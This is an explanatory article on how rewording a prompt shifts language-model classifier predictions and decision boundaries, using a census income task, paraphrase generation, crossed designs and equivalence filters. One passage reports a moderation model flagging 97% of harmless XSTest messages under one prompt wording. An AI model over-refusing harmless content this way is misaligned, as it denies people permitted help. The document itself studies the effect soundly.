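# Consistency of language-model predictions and decision boundaries when the prompt is reworded

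## The prediction task, its prompt and its decision boundary

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. These probabilities let the model serve as a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes. The user gives the model a prompt, a text containing the facts of a case and a question with two possible answers, and takes the answer with the higher probability as the prediction. Researchers have tried such classifiers on harmful messages, house prices, heart disease and personal income.

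The same question can be worded in many ways. "Does this person earn more than $50,000?" and "Is this person's income above $50,000?" mean the same thing, so a classifier should answer them alike. Language models do not always do so, a weakness researchers call prompt sensitivity. One practical problem is how to measure this dependence on wording. A more basic problem concerns the model's decision boundary, the line in the space of possible cases where a classifier's answer changes. If every rewording of the question moves that line, it is unclear whether the model has a boundary at all.

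### From a prompt to a label

In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) introduce the method with an example. The user gives the model the unfinished sentence "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The more probable word is the predicted class. The user needs no labelled examples and does not retrain the model.

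Predictions about people work the same way. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, turned records from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, into prompts. Each prompt places the person in a population (US residents surveyed in 2018), lists some facts about them, and ends with a multiple-choice question, for instance whether their income was A, below $50,000, or B, above it. The facts are the input. The fixed text around them is the template. Some of the model's probability goes to tokens other than the two letters, so Cruz and colleagues rescale. If P(above) and P(below) are the probabilities of the letters that stand for the two options, then

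score = P(above) / (P(above) + P(below))

and a score over 0.5 counts as a prediction of "above". The score looks like the chance that this person earns more than $50,000, but it can be a poor estimate of that chance. Most of the 17 models in the study ranked people by income rather well, while their scores sat far from the real frequencies. Models with extra training to follow instructions often gave scores near 0 or 1 even where the facts left the outcome wide open.

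The running example from here on is a smaller version of this task. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, kept only two facts, age and education. Age runs from 17 to 96 in whole years, which makes 80 values, and education has 24 levels from no schooling to a doctorate. That gives 80 × 24 = 1,920 possible inputs, few enough to put every one of them to a model. Shortened and in slightly different words (which makes it, strictly, already another version of theirs), a filled-in prompt runs:

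> Here are data on one respondent to a 2018 survey of US residents. Age: 42. Highest education: Bachelor's degree. Is this person's yearly income below $50,000 or above $50,000? Reply with one of the two options and nothing else.

To move on to the next person, one changes "42" or "Bachelor's degree" and leaves the rest alone.

### Greedy decoding, temperature and log-odds

The probabilities come from raw scores, or logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The logits 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08.

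The program then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "all". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks "all" 44% of the time. The program can adjust these probabilities by dividing every logit by a number, called the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to .59 and at 0.1 to .95, while at 100 the four tokens are about equally likely. Sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature falls, and "temperature 0" is the usual label for greedy decoding.

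For a task with two answers there is a more convenient quantity than the score. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of one class divided by that of the other:

log-odds = ln( P(above) / P(below) ) = logit(above) − logit(below)

The second equality holds because softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum, which cancels. The model predicts "above" when the log-odds are positive and "below" when they are negative. Log-odds of zero are a tie, with a score of 0.5, and a score of 0.9 corresponds to log-odds of about 2.2. Log-odds do not bunch up at the extremes as scores do. A rise in score from 0.5 to 0.67 adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, and so does a rise from 0.98 to 0.99.

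In the formula, dividing both logits by the temperature divides the log-odds by the same number, which changes their size but not their sign. Temperature therefore changes how often the model samples the less probable answer, but not which answer is more probable.

All this assumes that the answer depends on one token. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so there is no single pair of logits to compare. For such a model, P(above) has to mean the share of runs that end in "above", estimated by running the prompt many times.

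### The line between the two answers

The 1,920 inputs can be drawn as a grid, with age on the horizontal axis and education on the vertical axis. The decision boundary is where the predicted class changes, which is where the log-odds are zero. Because ages are in whole years, hardly any cell will have log-odds of exactly zero, so the boundary runs between neighbouring cells whose log-odds have opposite signs. For example, if the log-odds for people with an associate's degree are −0.2 at age 33 and 0.1 at age 34, the boundary on that row passes between those two ages.

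In logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the input values, so with two inputs the boundary is a straight line that can be computed from the weights. Nobody has such a formula for a language model, so Mayne and colleagues had to find the boundary by asking the model for a prediction on every input in the grid. The boundary may also be irregular. They point out that income does not have to rise steadily with age. A model that predicts "above" for a 50-year-old with a master's degree may well predict "below" for an 85-year-old with the same degree, and the "above" region could be completely surrounded by "below" predictions.

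The boundary describes the model's predictions, not people's actual incomes. Some 42-year-olds with a bachelor's degree earned more than $50,000 in 2018 and some earned less, so no boundary on this grid could classify everyone correctly. Mayne and colleagues do not assess accuracy because they study what the model predicts, whether or not the prediction is true.

### Input, template and chance

A classifier is working as intended when its prediction changes because the input changed, for example from "below" to "above" when the age goes from 22 to 45.

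The predicted class can also change because the template changed while the person stayed the same. Variants are prompts meant to pose the same task on the same input. A paraphrase is a variant that changes only the wording and keeps the layout, options and answer format. A flip occurs when two variants give different predicted classes for one input. In the simplest case, a paraphrase lowers the log-odds of every input by 0.5. Inputs whose log-odds were between 0 and 0.5 then flip to "below", all others keep their label, and the boundary shifts a little. Real effects need not be so uniform, but when Mayne and colleagues gave one model 50 versions of the income prompt, the unstable predictions lay in a narrow region around the boundary.

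Larger changes to the template can have much larger effects. Cruz and colleagues also asked their models to give the income probability as a number instead of choosing between letters. Accuracy on the same people fell from 72% to 48% for the instruction-trained version of Yi 34B, which means that the predicted class changed for at least 24 in every 100 people. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 74% to 78%.

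The remaining cause is chance. With sampling, the identical prompt may give "above" on one run and "below" on the next. The rate at which this happens is the noise floor, and people easily mistake it for an effect of wording. If someone tries two wordings once each at temperature 1, and the score is 0.6 under both, the answers will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) even though the wording makes no difference. At a score of 0.95, they will disagree about 10% of the time. Greedy decoding removes this variation in principle because, as Jurafsky and Martin note, the same model with the same context always produces the same string. But it is not always available. Mayne and colleagues ran six of their seven models at temperature 0, but the seventh, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, had a fixed temperature of 1.

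### Early history, 2020 to 2024

Testing for such changes came from software engineering, where testers often check a program from the outside by altering its input in ways that should not matter. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought these invariance tests to language systems. They swapped one place name for another in tweets about airlines, which should not change the sentiment. Google's commercial sentiment classifier changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases, and Microsoft's in 7.0%. Those tests varied the input, while Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, varied the question, using 328 phrasings of 38 kinds of fact. A model had to fill the blank in "Homeland premiered on ..." and again in "Homeland originally aired on ...". The most consistent model they tried, BERT-large, gave matching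 answers to 61% of such pairs. They also included a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. It was perfectly consistent but right 23% of the time, which shows that a model can be consistent without being accurate.

By 2023 researchers had turned to prompts for large language models. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting, such as colons, spaces and capitals, of prompts that contained worked examples. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. On one task, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. These are extreme cases; the median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested changes in wording, using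 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million test instances. They found that model rankings depended on how the instruction was phrased. On one task, T0pp came first under one phrasing and ninth under another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28% on average and improved a larger model of the same family by 46%.

### Why stability matters

Those studies used old models, and researchers dispute whether the early findings exaggerated the problem, as the title of *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) suggests. But *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, still describes current models as highly sensitive to wording and format. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave paraphrased factual and mathematical questions to 13 models, including GPT-4.1, using greedy decoding to avoid random sampling. Average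 accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 points because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Yet up to 23% of questions went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases got conflicting answers. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) attributed 54% of the variability on individual examples to the particular pairing of a template with an example, and found that a single template was rarely the best for all examples. Comparing two income prompts by overall accuracy could therefore miss most of what changed.

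The average is irrelevant to the person being assessed anyway. Cruz and colleagues imagine an employer who gives a model an applicant's CV and asks how likely the applicant is to do well in the job. An applicant close to the threshold may pass under one phrasing and fail under another, and an employer who wrote only one phrasing will never know. A style of phrasing known to be safe would help, but the evidence in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) is discouraging. The paper covers 50 prompts for judge models, which grade the output of other models. None of the six features of wording it examines consistently raised agreement between models scoring the same items.

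Rewording the prompt can also make a model's explanation of its prediction false. Mayne and colleagues describe a clinician whose model predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. The clinician asks what would have changed the prediction, and the model replies that it would have predicted low risk at 110. This reply is a self-generated counterfactual, a model's own edit of an input that is meant to change its prediction, and it is a claim about where the decision boundary lies. If the boundary is at 120 under one wording of the task and at 105 under another, the reply is true only under the first, and the patient's blood pressure target depends on how the prompt was worded.

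The practical effect of rewording a prompt is clearest in automated decisions. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for models that moderate content, includes a test on XSTest, a set of prompts designed to expose excessive caution. With the original prompt, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97% of the harmless messages. It flagged 49% with a reworded policy and 33% when the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" were swapped. It missed almost no harmful messages under any of the three prompts. On the same messages, the false alarm rate of another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed much less, from 21% with the original prompt to 24% with the reworded policy and 16% with the swapped letters. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the model, and a developer who tests only one wording can't tell how sensitive their model is to rewording.

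## Writing many versions of one prompt

A developer who wants to know how much a prediction depends on wording needs several prompts that pose the same task. The first step is to list what must stay the same. For the income prompt, that is the person's age and education, the quantity (one person's income over one year), the $50,000 threshold, the two options, and the time and place (2018 in the United States). If any of these changes, the right answer may change too, and a different prediction is no longer evidence of sensitivity to wording.

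The rest of the template can vary. The developer can reword the question, put it before or after the data, present the facts as a list or a table, replace colons with dashes, or mention "above" before "below". The options can appear as A and B, as 1 and 2, or in full, and the model can reply with a single word or in JSON, a format that programs read easily. The checklist in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) adds the length of the prompt, the position of the relevant facts in a long text, and whether the prompt asks one question or several.

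*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sorts prompt changes into four families: word-level damage such as typos and missing spaces, stray characters at either end of the prompt, added material such as personas or emotional phrases, and paraphrases. Added material is the doubtful family for testing a classifier's consistency, because some of it could reasonably change the decision boundary. "You are a cautious loan officer" could do so, but "I really need this to be right" has no bearing on the respondent's income.

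Replacing even one word can change a prompt's meaning, because whether two words mean the same thing depends on context. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives the example of "bank", which can become "financial institute" in a sentence about depositing money but not in one about mooring a boat. In the income prompt, "earnings" looks like a synonym of "income", but a pension is income and not earnings. The difference hardly matters for a 30-year-old but could decide the answer for an 80-year-old, and the grid includes both ages. Wahle therefore recommends breaking paraphrases down by type, such as a replaced word or a changed sentence structure. Simply labeling two texts as paraphrases doesn't show which change kept the meaning and which one broke it.

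### Writing by hand and asking a model

Someone who writes variants by hand knows what each one changes and may notice that "earnings" is wrong, but the work is laborious. Fifty contributors from more than 25 institutions used BigScience's *PromptSource*, a toolkit for writing and sharing prompts, to write 2,000 prompts for 170 datasets, or about 12 per dataset. A person writing 30 versions alone will probably fall back on a few habits well before finishing.

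A language model can write many versions of a prompt in minutes. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five rephrasings of nearly every question in a set of 53,966. The model refused only 31, mostly because of explicit language. The output depends on the instruction, though, and Mayne and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 two very different instructions.

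Using the short, four-sentence instruction, o3 wrote the 50 versions of the income prompt. It had to vary the opening, the order of the choices and the structure of the question. It could change the question itself, but "should make sure it is asking the same thing", and it could slightly change the part about JSON.

Mayne and colleagues print six of the resulting versions, which are more alike than the instruction required. All six keep the two lines of data word for word and include the question "What is this person's estimated yearly income?" Nearly all the new wording is in the opening sentences, and three of the six put "above" first. Some content that was meant to stay fixed also changed. One version describes the survey as "nationally-representative", which the original does not. Another tells the model to categorise the participant's "annual earnings", although the question further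 down still says income. A third begins "Examine the 2018 survey respondent information that follows" and never names the United States, so the model can infer the country only from the dollar signs and the American school levels. These changes are small and may have had no effect, but they occur in three of only six examples.

The long instruction was for a different prompt. In the house-price task, the model first predicts whether a house costs more than $1.5 million and then has to revise the house's data so that its own answer would change. Mayne and colleagues wanted 20 versions of the request for a revision, and they gave o3 three lists:

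- **What must remain:** the slot for the opposite answer, all permitted values, the names of the four features, the JSON format, the order of the instructions, and the point that the answer to be changed is the model's own.
- **What may change:** the opening sentence, the tone (as long as it never became informal), the order of the features, and the choice between bullets and numbers.
- **What must not come in:** extra features, example values, other output formats, and any request to keep the revision small.

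The ban on small revisions shows what such a list is for. Mayne and colleagues also ran the experiment with a prompt that did ask for the smallest possible change. If o3 had slipped the word "minimal" into a few variants, it would have turned one experimental condition into the other. A good list of prohibitions names the particular additions that would ruin the particular test. For the income prompt it might look like this:

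> Write 20 versions of the prompt below. Keep the slots for age and education, the year 2018, the United States, the words "yearly income", the figure $50,000 and both options exactly as they are. You may reword the opening and the question and change the order of the sentences. Do not add facts about the person, hints about typical incomes, words such as "roughly" or "probably", or advice on how to reach the answer. After each version, list what you changed.

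The ban on "roughly" is there because of *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), in which Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote instructions using five strategies that the paper calls semantically equivalent. One strategy adds substantial unrelated background, such as historical trivia. Another introduces ambiguity through hedges like "roughly" and through conditional clauses. These are reasonable stress tests, but they do not produce equivalent prompts. "Is this person's income roughly above $50,000?" is vaguer than the original question, and the vagueness matters most for people near the boundary, where flips are most likely anyway.

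### Rules, wrappers and format grammars

Other methods give the generator less freedom. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) built one pipeline that changes words and another that changes sentence structure. In the word pipeline, Llama 3.3 70B is instructed to replace words with synonyms that fit the context while preserving the meaning and the technical terms. It must return the new text with a list of every substitution, so a reader can check each one.

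The structure pipeline starts with a parser, a program that labels the grammatical parts of a sentence. Fixed rules then determine which transformations are possible. For example, an active sentence can be made passive only if it has a subject and a direct object, the subject is not "it", and the main verb is not "have". If several transformations qualify, the pipeline picks one at random. Llama then applies the transformation to the main clause only. The rules guarantee a known type of change, but they can produce sentences that no one would write. For example, the passive rule turns "Does this person earn more than $50,000?" into "Is more than $50,000 earned by this person?"

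Across 23 models, synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 7.72 percentage points on average, and structural changes lowered it by 1.64. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface vocabulary than on grammar. But their own example suggests that part of the gap arose because synonyms made some questions harder. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the pipeline replaced the correct answer, "Hierarchy of needs", which is the name of Maslow's theory, with "Ladder of necessities", which is not the name of anything. On SQuAD, a reading test where the pipeline had to leave the answer in the passage untouched, the two kinds of change lowered scores by similar amounts (3.38 and 2.72 points on a measure of word overlap). The tests differ in other ways too, so this comparison is not conclusive, but it is a reason to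 keep the answer options unchanged when a model substitutes synonyms.

The most cautious method keeps the original wording and uses code to add neutral text around it, such as "Please consider the following case." *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) used both these wrappers and model-written paraphrases in a task where models labelled rules as either checkable by a fixed procedure or dependent on judgment. When a label changes under a paraphrase, the paraphrasing model may have altered the rule and the model checking the paraphrases may have missed it. Wrappers avoid this problem because no model writes or approves them. However, they cover very little of the way people vary their language, and they can't replace paraphrases as a test of stability. Of the four models Rhodes compared, GPT-4o was the most stable under paraphrases and the least stable under wrappers.

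Layout can be left to code as well. Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar of prompt formats, a set of rules for assembling a prompt from parts. Each field consists of a descriptor such as "Age", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the value. A further string joins the fields together. One format for the income data would be

Age: 42 || Highest education: Bachelor's degree

and another would be

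AGE - 42, HIGHEST EDUCATION - Bachelor's degree

Three ways of capitalising the descriptors, four separators and three joining strings already give 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 formats, and a program can draw from them at random. In this grammar, two formats count as equivalent only if they have the same structure and descriptors, so no word is ever replaced. Sclar and colleagues added restrictions to keep the results natural. For instance, if the fields are on one line, a line break cannot separate a descriptor from its value. They also made the instruction follow the format, so when the options change from letters to Roman numerals, any mention of the letters has to change too, which someone editing by hand can easily forget.

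### Crossing the changes

Several tools now combine these methods and produce variants in bulk. *PromptSuite* (Habba, Dahan and colleagues, 2025) divides a prompt into the instruction, the format, any worked examples, and the case itself. The user chooses which parts to vary and how, and the tool combines the results, so three versions of the instruction and three of the format make nine variants. Because the numbers multiply, the tool can also draw a random subset. The options need some care because "formatting" includes typos, and another setting has a model add related text to the case, which for the income prompt could mean new facts about the respondent. Two annotators judged that 96% of a sample of 100 paraphrases kept the meaning; one of the failures had replaced "sentiment" with "emotional tone". *QSTN* (2025) is a similar tool for questionnaires that also extracts the answers from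 all the variants.

Combining every version of each part with every version of the others is called a crossed design. For the income prompt, one could cross five wordings, two option orders and three layouts. The wordings need slots for the options, since otherwise they would fix the order:

1. Is this person's yearly income [option] or [option]?
2. Does this person have a yearly income [option] or [option]?
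3. Decide whether this person's yearly income is [option] or [option].
4. Which is true of this person's yearly income: is it [option] or [option]?
5. How high is this person's yearly income: [option] or [option]?

The slots hold "below $50,000" and "above $50,000", in either order. The three layouts put age and education on one line, in a bulleted list or in a small table, always with the same words. This gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 variants built from only ten parts, so a person can check each part carefully.

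In an invented example of a respondent near the boundary, the log-odds of "above" average 0.35 over all 30 variants. Naming "above" first adds 0.4, and naming "below" first subtracts 0.4. The five wordings add −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the three layouts add −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The model then predicts "above" under 21 variants and "below" under 9.

If the 30 paraphrases were an unstructured list, the analysis might conclude only that the prediction is unstable, with a 21 to 9 split. The crossed design also lets researchers compare averages.

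| Part of the prompt | Average log-odds for each version | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | −0.05 ("below" first), 0.75 ("above" first) | 0.80 |
| Wording | 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Layout | 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 | 0.20 |

Option order matters most, and all nine "below" predictions come from variants that name "below" first. The 15 variants with "below" first use the same combinations of wording and layout as the 15 with "above" first, so wording and layout can't explain the difference. Comparisons between wordings and between layouts are balanced in the same way, with each wording appearing in six variants and each layout in ten.

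In a loose list, several things change at once. Each of the six printed versions from Mayne and colleagues has its own opening, so no two of them differ only in the order of the options. If two of them gave different predictions, we couldn't tell whether the order or the opening caused the difference. A long list with the order assigned at random would still give a usable estimate of the effect of order, but not of the effect of each wording, because the effect of a wording that occurs only once can't be separated from the effects of the order and layout used with it.

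A crossed design also reveals interactions, where the effect of one part depends on another. For example, option order might matter only when the facts are in a table. Comparing the two orders within each layout, with five matched pairs per layout, would show this. Starting from one prompt and changing one part at a time takes fewer prompts, 1 + 4 + 1 + 2 = 8 instead of 30. On the full grid of 1,920 inputs, that means 15,360 predictions instead of 57,600. But this method cannot reveal an interaction, because the second option order appears in only one layout and its effect in the other two is unknown. As a compromise, Habba and colleagues suggest varying each part on a small sample of cases, then running more predictions on the parts that turned out to matter. This pilot needs to use the task being studied, because the parts that matter can differ between tasks. In their tests, editing the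 worked examples made Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy vary widely on a set of graduate-level science questions but had almost no effect on the other tasks.

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, had 13 small open models answer personality questionnaires in the role of a described person. They wrote or collected five versions each of the description, the instruction, the questionnaire item and the option symbols, and combined them in every possible way, giving 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 prompts for every person and item. In most models, changing the instruction or the symbols moved the answers further than rewording the description or the item did. A change in meaning could explain the effect of rewording an item, but it can hardly explain the effect of replacing 1–5 with A–E. Much of the remaining variation came from interactions between these parts, which a set of eight or ten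 prompts varied one part at a time would have missed.

Combining fewer variations can also be useful. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) uses only four variants, with the options in full or with letters, and in the original or reversed order. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tests models on questions about images and uses a statistical model to estimate the effect of each formatting choice separately. Labelling the options with capital letters instead of lowercase ones raised accuracy by about 6 points.

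### Whose phrasings the variants represent

Crossing shows which change matters among the versions someone has written. It doesn't cover versions nobody thought of, and a single generator misses many of them. All its variants reflect one model's style of well-written prompt. If it writes 50 of them in one reply, each new one also follows the pattern of those before it. The six openings from o3, which include "Examine the 2018 survey respondent information" and "Study the following 2018 U.S. resident survey entry", are typical. None resembles what a hurried person might type, such as "42, bachelors, over or under 50k?" Wahle notes that paraphrases from language models can have predictable characteristics that help distinguish them from human writing.

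This sameness may make models look more consistent than they are. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases by GPT-4o did little harm to most models' performance. They suggest that the models may cope well with rewording, or that the paraphraser may have standardised the language and so made the questions easier. They also raise the possibility that models do better on text written by a model.

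If 46 of 50 variants written by o3 agree, we can't conclude that 92% of the phrasings people would use agree, because the 50 are not a random sample of those phrasings. They also resemble each other, so they carry less information than 50 independent variants would. Using several models to write the variants helps somewhat. Asking several people helps more, especially if they see only a description of the task, because they would imitate the original prompt if they saw it.

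Who should write the versions depends on how the prompt will be used. A company that will run one fixed template needs versions its own developers might have written, and can leave out typos. A chatbot that takes questions from the public should be tested with typos and fragments, and the best source is what users have typed. Schwager and colleagues similarly limit their claim to prompts that researchers might realistically design.

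Selection can also have the opposite effect. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark with four variants of each of 315 prompts, kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it at least once in four attempts. This filter collects hard cases well, but the failure rate on those variants is a poor guide to how often an ordinary rewording causes failure, because the filter removed the easy rewordings before the test.

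## Checking that the versions ask the same question

A changed prediction counts against a model only if the two prompts mean the same thing. For example, a 20-year-old with one year of college probably has an income below $50,000, but if she lives with her parents, her household income is probably above that. A model that answers "below" for "income" and "above" for "household income" has changed its prediction for a good reason. Someone has to check that the variants are equivalent before running them, because anyone who has seen the answers will be tempted to discard the variants that changed the prediction.

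### Three standards of equivalence

The loosest standard is that both prompts have the same correct answer for the given input. Questions about "income" and "household income" meet it for anyone who lives alone. But "Is this person's income above $50,000?" and "Is this person's income above $20,000?" also meet it if the person's income is $60,000, even though they are different questions. The standard also suits prediction poorly, because the model is given only an age and an education level and has to predict the more probable answer from those. The more probable answer can differ between two prompts even when the correct answers are the same.

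Prompts with the same truth conditions have the same correct answer in every possible case. One can test this by hand by looking for a respondent for whom the correct answers differ. Replacing "income" with "household income" fails this test because a student with a low income may live with high-earning parents. Replacing "above $50,000" with "$50,000 or more" fails because the correct answer changes for anyone who reports exactly $50,000, and people often give round numbers in surveys.

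The word "likely" is harder to judge. Changing "Is this person's income above $50,000?" to "Is this person's income likely above $50,000?" turns a question about the income into one about the evidence. For a 50-year-old with a master's degree who makes $40,000, the correct answer is probably no to the first question and yes to the second. The model cannot see the income and has to go by likelihood in both cases, but the two wordings may still set different thresholds, since many readers would not call something likely at 51%. If a model takes the word to mean at least 60%, its boundary moves from log-odds of 0 to ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, and every input in between changes its answer from yes to no without any mistake by the model.

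The strictest standard is that the prompts convey the same information, including what a reader would infer from tone or emphasis. "Is this person's income even above $50,000?" has the same truth conditions as the question without "even", but it suggests that the writer doubts it. If the prediction flips, whether that is a fault depends on why the word is there. In conversation, people usually have a reason for writing "even", so it is sensible to take it into account. In a template, the same "even" accompanies all 1,920 inputs and carries no information about any of them. The model cannot tell from a single prompt which situation it is in. A developer can avoid the problem by leaving such words out, but probably no two wordings convey exactly the same thing, so a test that applied this standard strictly would have no paraphrases left. For a classifier, the versions must at least have identical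 truth conditions, but their tone can match only to a degree.

The similarity scores that researchers often report can miss differences in what prompts ask. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, the similarity between prompts averaged 0.93, well above the usual threshold of 0.80, but annotators gave an average rating of 76 out of 100 for whether two prompts required the same evaluation task. Similarity can stay high even when most of a text is cut. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) shortened codebooks, the instructions that researchers write for human annotators. They cut one section from 735 words to 158, and its similarity to the original was still 0.80, though they used a different embedding model.

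### A filter in three stages

Faghih and colleagues checked their paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions more thoroughly. Their first stage removes paraphrases that barely differ from the original. A program counts the words that the two texts share, divides by the length of the shorter text, and rejects the paraphrase if the result is 0.8 or more. For example, "Does this person's household take in more than $50,000 a year?" shares three words with the seven-word question "Is this person's yearly income above $50,000?" The overlap is 3/7, or 0.43, so the paraphrase passes even though it asks about the household's income instead of the person's, because this stage doesn't check meaning.

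In the second stage, GPT-4.1-mini receives both questions and outputs yes or no. Its instructions cover all three standards at once: whether the questions have the same intent, sentiment and assumptions; whether the paraphrase adds or drops a constraint; and whether one could answer both the same way.

The third stage uses a smaller model trained to recognise entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The filter requires entailment in both directions, with a score threshold of 0.75. The household example shows why both directions are needed. If a person's own income is above $50,000, the household's income is too (unless a relative has lost money), so the original entails the paraphrase. But the paraphrase doesn't entail the original, so it should fail.

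Five annotators then judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing". They agreed with the filter on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on 98.0% from TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The questions in a pair only had to be interchangeable without changing the answer. Requiring the same tone would not have made sense, because Faghih and colleagues had requested some of the paraphrases in a casual, confident or supportive tone.

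Small error rates add up when each question has many paraphrases. If 7.6% of the paraphrases that pass are faulty, and faults occur independently, then 1 − 0.924⁸, or 47%, of questions with eight paraphrases have at least one faulty one. The real share is probably lower because faults will cluster on questions that are hard to rephrase. A faulty paraphrase also need not change the answer, but when it does, it inflates any statistic that counts a whole set as inconsistent because of one deviating answer. Faulty paraphrases cannot explain most of the inconsistency that Faghih and colleagues found. On TruthfulQA, where the same calculation gives 15%, one small model contradicted itself on 47% of the sets.

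### Models that certify their own test

GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, judged them and was also one of the 13 models tested, which probably makes it look more consistent than it is. If it misses a change of meaning when judging a paraphrase, it may miss the change again when answering, and so give the same answer to both versions. A model that detected the change would answer differently and look inconsistent. GPT-4.1-mini may also reject a sound paraphrase because it misinterprets the wording, which would exclude from the test the wording it is most likely to get wrong.

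Faghih and colleagues therefore repeated the GSM8K analysis using only paraphrases that a second judge, GPT-5, also approved. This raised agreement with human judgments to about 97.7%. They conclude that their findings do not depend on the filter, which is right for weak models. The share of questions on which Llama 3 8B's answer to the original wording differed from its majority answer fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. But it fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Faulty paraphrases had probably caused much of the inconsistency in these stronger models, although GPT-5 may also have rejected sound paraphrases that were merely difficult. More consistent models need to be tested with cleaner paraphrases, because otherwise most of the measured inconsistency may come from errors in the paraphrases.

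Adding judges can remove valid paraphrases along with faulty ones. GPT-5 reduced the average number of paraphrases per question from 8.4 to 7.3, while GPT-5.4-mini reduced it to 4.4, so GPT-5 must have accepted most of what GPT-5.4-mini rejected. A strict judge is likely to keep conventional sentences. "42, bachelors, over or under 50k?" is a valid version of the income question, but it could easily fail an entailment test designed for full sentences. Faghih and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call their results a conservative lower bound on instability. That description is fair as long as few faulty paraphrases remain, since those increase the measured instability.

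The overlap rule can also remove useful variants. Three of the five wordings proposed earlier for the crossed design contain every word of the first one, so their overlap with it is 1. Variants that only reverse the options or change the layout also have an overlap of 1. The rule makes sense for a study of paraphrases, but not for one that measures the effect of small edits.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, divided the rewriting and checking more carefully. They studied whether models rescue a person or animal in little danger before an object that is about to be damaged. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote their 285 prompts, and two models from other developers, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, judged the results without seeing each other's verdicts, although GLM 5.3 Flash was also one of the models tested. Each judge separately assessed meaning, task constraints,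 natural English and whether the wording had really changed. A single objection excluded a rewrite, which left 262, and the researchers read 50 of those themselves without finding a change of meaning. However, one accepted rewrite, about a dog and a watercolour in the rain, mentions the painting first, while the original mentions the dog first. This doesn't alter the truth conditions, but the change of emphasis might matter in a test of priorities.

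The income task hardly needs a model judge, because its 30 crossed variants contain only five wordings, which two people can compare in a few minutes. A judge becomes useful with hundreds of paraphrases. Including some pairs known to differ in meaning, such as those that introduce "household income" or "likely above", is a good way to test how many the judge catches.

### Prompts that leave the task unstated

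It is hard to judge whether two prompts ask the same question when neither states the task fully. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, argue that such prompts cause much of the sensitivity found in earlier studies. They compared ten minimal prompts with ten full instructions on each of seven datasets, using five open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. A minimal prompt for film reviews is the review followed by "All in all, the film was", with "positive" and "negative" as the two candidate next tokens. The full instructions name the task and list the permitted labels.

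On the multiple-choice datasets, full instructions reduced the spread in accuracy between prompts from 20–30% to 2–3%, while average accuracy rose by only about 3%. The label probabilities help to explain this. After a minimal prompt, they were between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹, so the model would almost never have produced any of the labels. The classifier still returns a label in such a case, because the log-odds still have a sign, but it does so by comparing two very unlikely continuations.

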